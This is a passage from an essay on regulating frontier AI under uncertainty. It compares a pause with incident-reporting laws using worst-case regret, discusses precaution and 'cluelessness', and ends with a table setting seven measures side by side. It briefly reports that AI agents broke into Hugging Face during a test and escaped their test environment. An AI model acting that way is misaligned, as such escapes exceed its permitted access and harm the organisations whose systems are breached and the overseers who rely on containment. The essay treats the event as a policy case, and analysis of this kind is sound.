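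This advantage comes entirely from the government's response. If nobody acts on the evidence, the loss from careless developers returns to 80, and the pause again has the smallest worst-case regret. If the government has a probability *a* of acting, the expected loss in that future is 80 − 30*a* and the regret is 40 − 30*a*. The regret is below 32 when *a* is above about 27%. A supporter of reporting laws therefore needs to show that a legislature has a fair chance of acting on what it learns. California's governor did propose stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach, but most of the evidence had come from the companies and outside investigators. The legislature had still not acted by early December.

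A law could make action more likely by specifying the response in advance. For example, it could require a developer whose models escape from a test environment to suspend similar tests until an inspector approves its repairs. Legislators would have to know which events to watch for, and SB 53's drafters got this wrong, but an escape from a test environment is now an obvious event to include.

Evidence also has to arrive before the catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might be unable to detect or recover from the most severe losses of control, so monitoring after a model's release is necessary but not sufficient. They add that researchers can't responsibly test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions, which may limit how good the evidence can get. A government that waits for proof of these dangers might get it too late to use it. In the example, reporting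 beats the pause on regret only if acting on the evidence brings the loss from careless developers below 72. That could happen only if the warning came before most of the damage.

*AI under great uncertainty*, a 2021 article on the use of AI in the public sector, recommends that officials who lack the information for a good decision pay attention to how they frame the decision and how they spread it over time. A law that California can strengthen next year depends less on this year's knowledge than a law meant to last for decades. Waiting to strengthen the law does little harm only if the danger grows slowly enough for the later steps to matter.

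### Who chooses the futures?

A critic can object that the example still guesses probabilities but hides the guesses in its list of futures. This is largely true of the equal weights. Suppose someone splits the future with careless developers into two, one where a model escapes and one where a thief steals it, and keeps the losses the same. Each of the four futures then gets a weight of a quarter, and the average loss is 50 for the pause and 55 for reporting. The pause now wins only because the split raised the weight on carelessness from a third to a half.

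Dividing a future in this way doesn't affect the worst loss or the worst regret. Comparisons based on them can change, however, if a future is left out or an extreme one is added. If the list included a future where the government used its powers over AI to set up a dictatorship, the pause could easily have the worst loss and the worst regret. If it included one where a careless developer's AI system killed everyone, having no rule would look far worse than it does now.

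The problem is particularly bad for AI because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug damages the liver but does know what liver damage is. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. After July 2026, for example, a government might prepare thoroughly for agents that break out of a hacking test but neglect a very different kind of disaster.

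Their remedy is to have one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group, with the skills of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and damage of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The Treasury has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind direction. Such exercises can add futures to the list and expose implausible ones, but they can't show that the list is complete, and the probabilities are still guesses.

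Listing the conditions under which a particular law would fail helps more than trying to imagine every future. A transparency law would fail, for example, if companies left out important information or officials didn't respond to what they read. A pause would fail if a rival kept going. Opponents of the law can add to the list, and they have a reason to look hard. The list still involves judgement, but each item is specific enough to challenge.

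### Precaution on both sides

Tokson argues that when a new technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody can calculate the risk, governments may choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He thinks this justifies meaningful regulation of AI now, and he described SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

The rule doesn't by itself favour stricter regulation. In the example it favours reporting over a pause, because the pause's worst outcome is worse. Opponents of a pause argue similarly when they warn that an authoritarian state could build powerful AI first. Supporters reply that the worst case without a pause is extinction. Both sides can claim to be cautious because they are trying to prevent different disasters.

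In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a restriction needs a stronger justification if the government acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if the burden falls on people not directly responsible for them, or if officials bypass the normal lawmaking process. By these criteria, an executive order that stopped all frontier training would need a much stronger justification than a law on incident reports. They consider chip controls a modest intervention, since countries often restrict sensitive exports, but they doubt that the controls delay the spread of dangerous abilities by more than a few months.

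These questions are sensible, but events have weakened one of the answers. The essay, published in May 2026, is mainly about misuse, where the person who does the harm is usually not the developer. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running. A rule about how developers contain their models puts the burden on the company that created the danger and responds to harm that has already happened.

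Their principle about freedom also applies to developers. If a state shouldn't restrict developers based on beliefs that reasonable people reject, it is hard to see why developers may expose everyone else to a danger based on the belief that it is small. Many reasonable people reject that belief too.

Precaution should also apply to policies that make AI more widely available. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends promoting competition, including through open models, but acknowledges that this could make superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can undo the release of an open model, so by their own standard of robustness, promoting open models is a weaker candidate than incident reporting.

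So both sides should have to explain how their worst case would come about. This won't produce a probability, but it rules out the bare claim that a regulation might have terrible consequences nobody has thought of.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves discusses a more serious version of that last claim, the worry that we can never know which of our actions are best, because their unforeseeable effects are probably much larger than the ones we can foresee. For example, helping an old woman across the road might hold up a driver for a few seconds. That delay may change when he conceives a child and so which child is born. Over the centuries, that child's descendants could include a tyrant or someone who prevents a war.

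Greaves argues that such cases needn't worry us. Helping the woman could lead to a tyrant, but so could not helping her, and you have no reason to think either more likely. These effects therefore cancel when you calculate the expected value. If an action has a foreseeable benefit of 5 and an equal chance of an unforeseeable effect of +1,000 or −1,000, its expected benefit is still 5.

She thinks other cases are much harder, because we have specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and don't know how to weigh them against each other. Suppose the chance of the bad effect in the last example is between 49% and 51%. The action's expected benefit is +25 at 49% and −15 at 51%, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell whether the benefit is positive.

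Most AI measures have effects of both kinds. SB 53 changes which jobs some lawyers take and how long some meetings last, and any of this might affect the history of AI. These effects can be treated as cancelling out, because nobody has a reason to think they make disaster more likely rather than less. But there are specific reasons to expect that making companies' promises enforceable will lead them to promise less and to keep more of what they promise, and there is no reason to assume that these two effects cancel out.

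Chip controls are a clearer example of the hard case. They may give defenders more time, but they may also send more chips to American developers and make an agreement with China less likely. These opposing effects don't necessarily cancel, so someone has to compare them, and it may still be unclear whether the controls help or harm overall. A weak law raises the same problem because it may lead to a stronger one or take its place.

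A government can't escape this problem by doing nothing, because leaving developers alone also has large effects that are hard to weigh, including on who controls AI and how carefully they use it. Cluelessness therefore doesn't justify having no rule. It does favour measures whose main effects are quick and easy to check, because officials can at least learn whether the first steps worked. For example, a government can test within weeks whether DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders, but it may take decades to find out how chip controls affected relations with China.

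### The seven measures side by side

A government that can undo a mistake needs less confidence before it acts, so it matters how reversible each measure is. The United States eventually lifted most of its restrictions on encryption software after court rulings and changes of policy, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount. But repealing a rule doesn't always undo its effects. If China builds its own chip industry in response to export controls, the factories will remain when the controls end. Waiting can also be irreversible if someone releases a dangerous open model in the meantime.

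The table compares the seven measures on this and three other points.

| Measure | What the regulator must know | Evidence so far | If it fails | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law (California) | Which events and documents are worth reporting | Less than a year in force; did not cover the Hugging Face breach | Mostly useless; slightly harmful if companies promise or test less | Easy to amend, though other states have copied its definitions |
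| Liability | Who caused the harm; under negligence, also what reasonable care is | Economic theory and a mixed record for insurers in other industries | Mostly useless against harm larger than the company can pay for; harmful if insurance makes developers careless | Fairly easy to change for future harm |
| Outside inspection (EU and Illinois) | What developers promised; to judge safety, also which tests predict danger | A good randomised trial on pollution; almost none on AI | Useless if auditors are lenient; harmful if a test gets out or a certificate misleads | Rules are easy to change, but an escaped model may be hard to recover |
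| Minimum safety standard | How safe products would be without it | A mathematical proof under strong assumptions; no measurements from AI companies | Harmful if a low standard lets developers cut back | Easy to raise, if officials notice the problem |
| Screening DNA orders | Which sequences and customers are dangerous | Good tests of the software; no measure of attacks prevented | Mostly useless; some delay to research | Easy, and the software needs regular updates anyway |
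| Limits on selling chips to China | How powerful a chip is, and how China and American developers will respond | Clear evidence of scarcity; unclear effect on China's lag and on safety | Useless if chips leak; harmful if American developers speed up or agreement becomes harder | Licences can change in a day; Chinese factories and mistrust remain |
| Pause or slowdown | What to stop, when to start and resume, and who else will stop | A few short pauses by companies; otherwise forecasts and theory | Useless if research continues; harmful if careless rivals take the lead or progress jumps afterwards | Easy to end, but a lost lead and a stock of unused chips remain |
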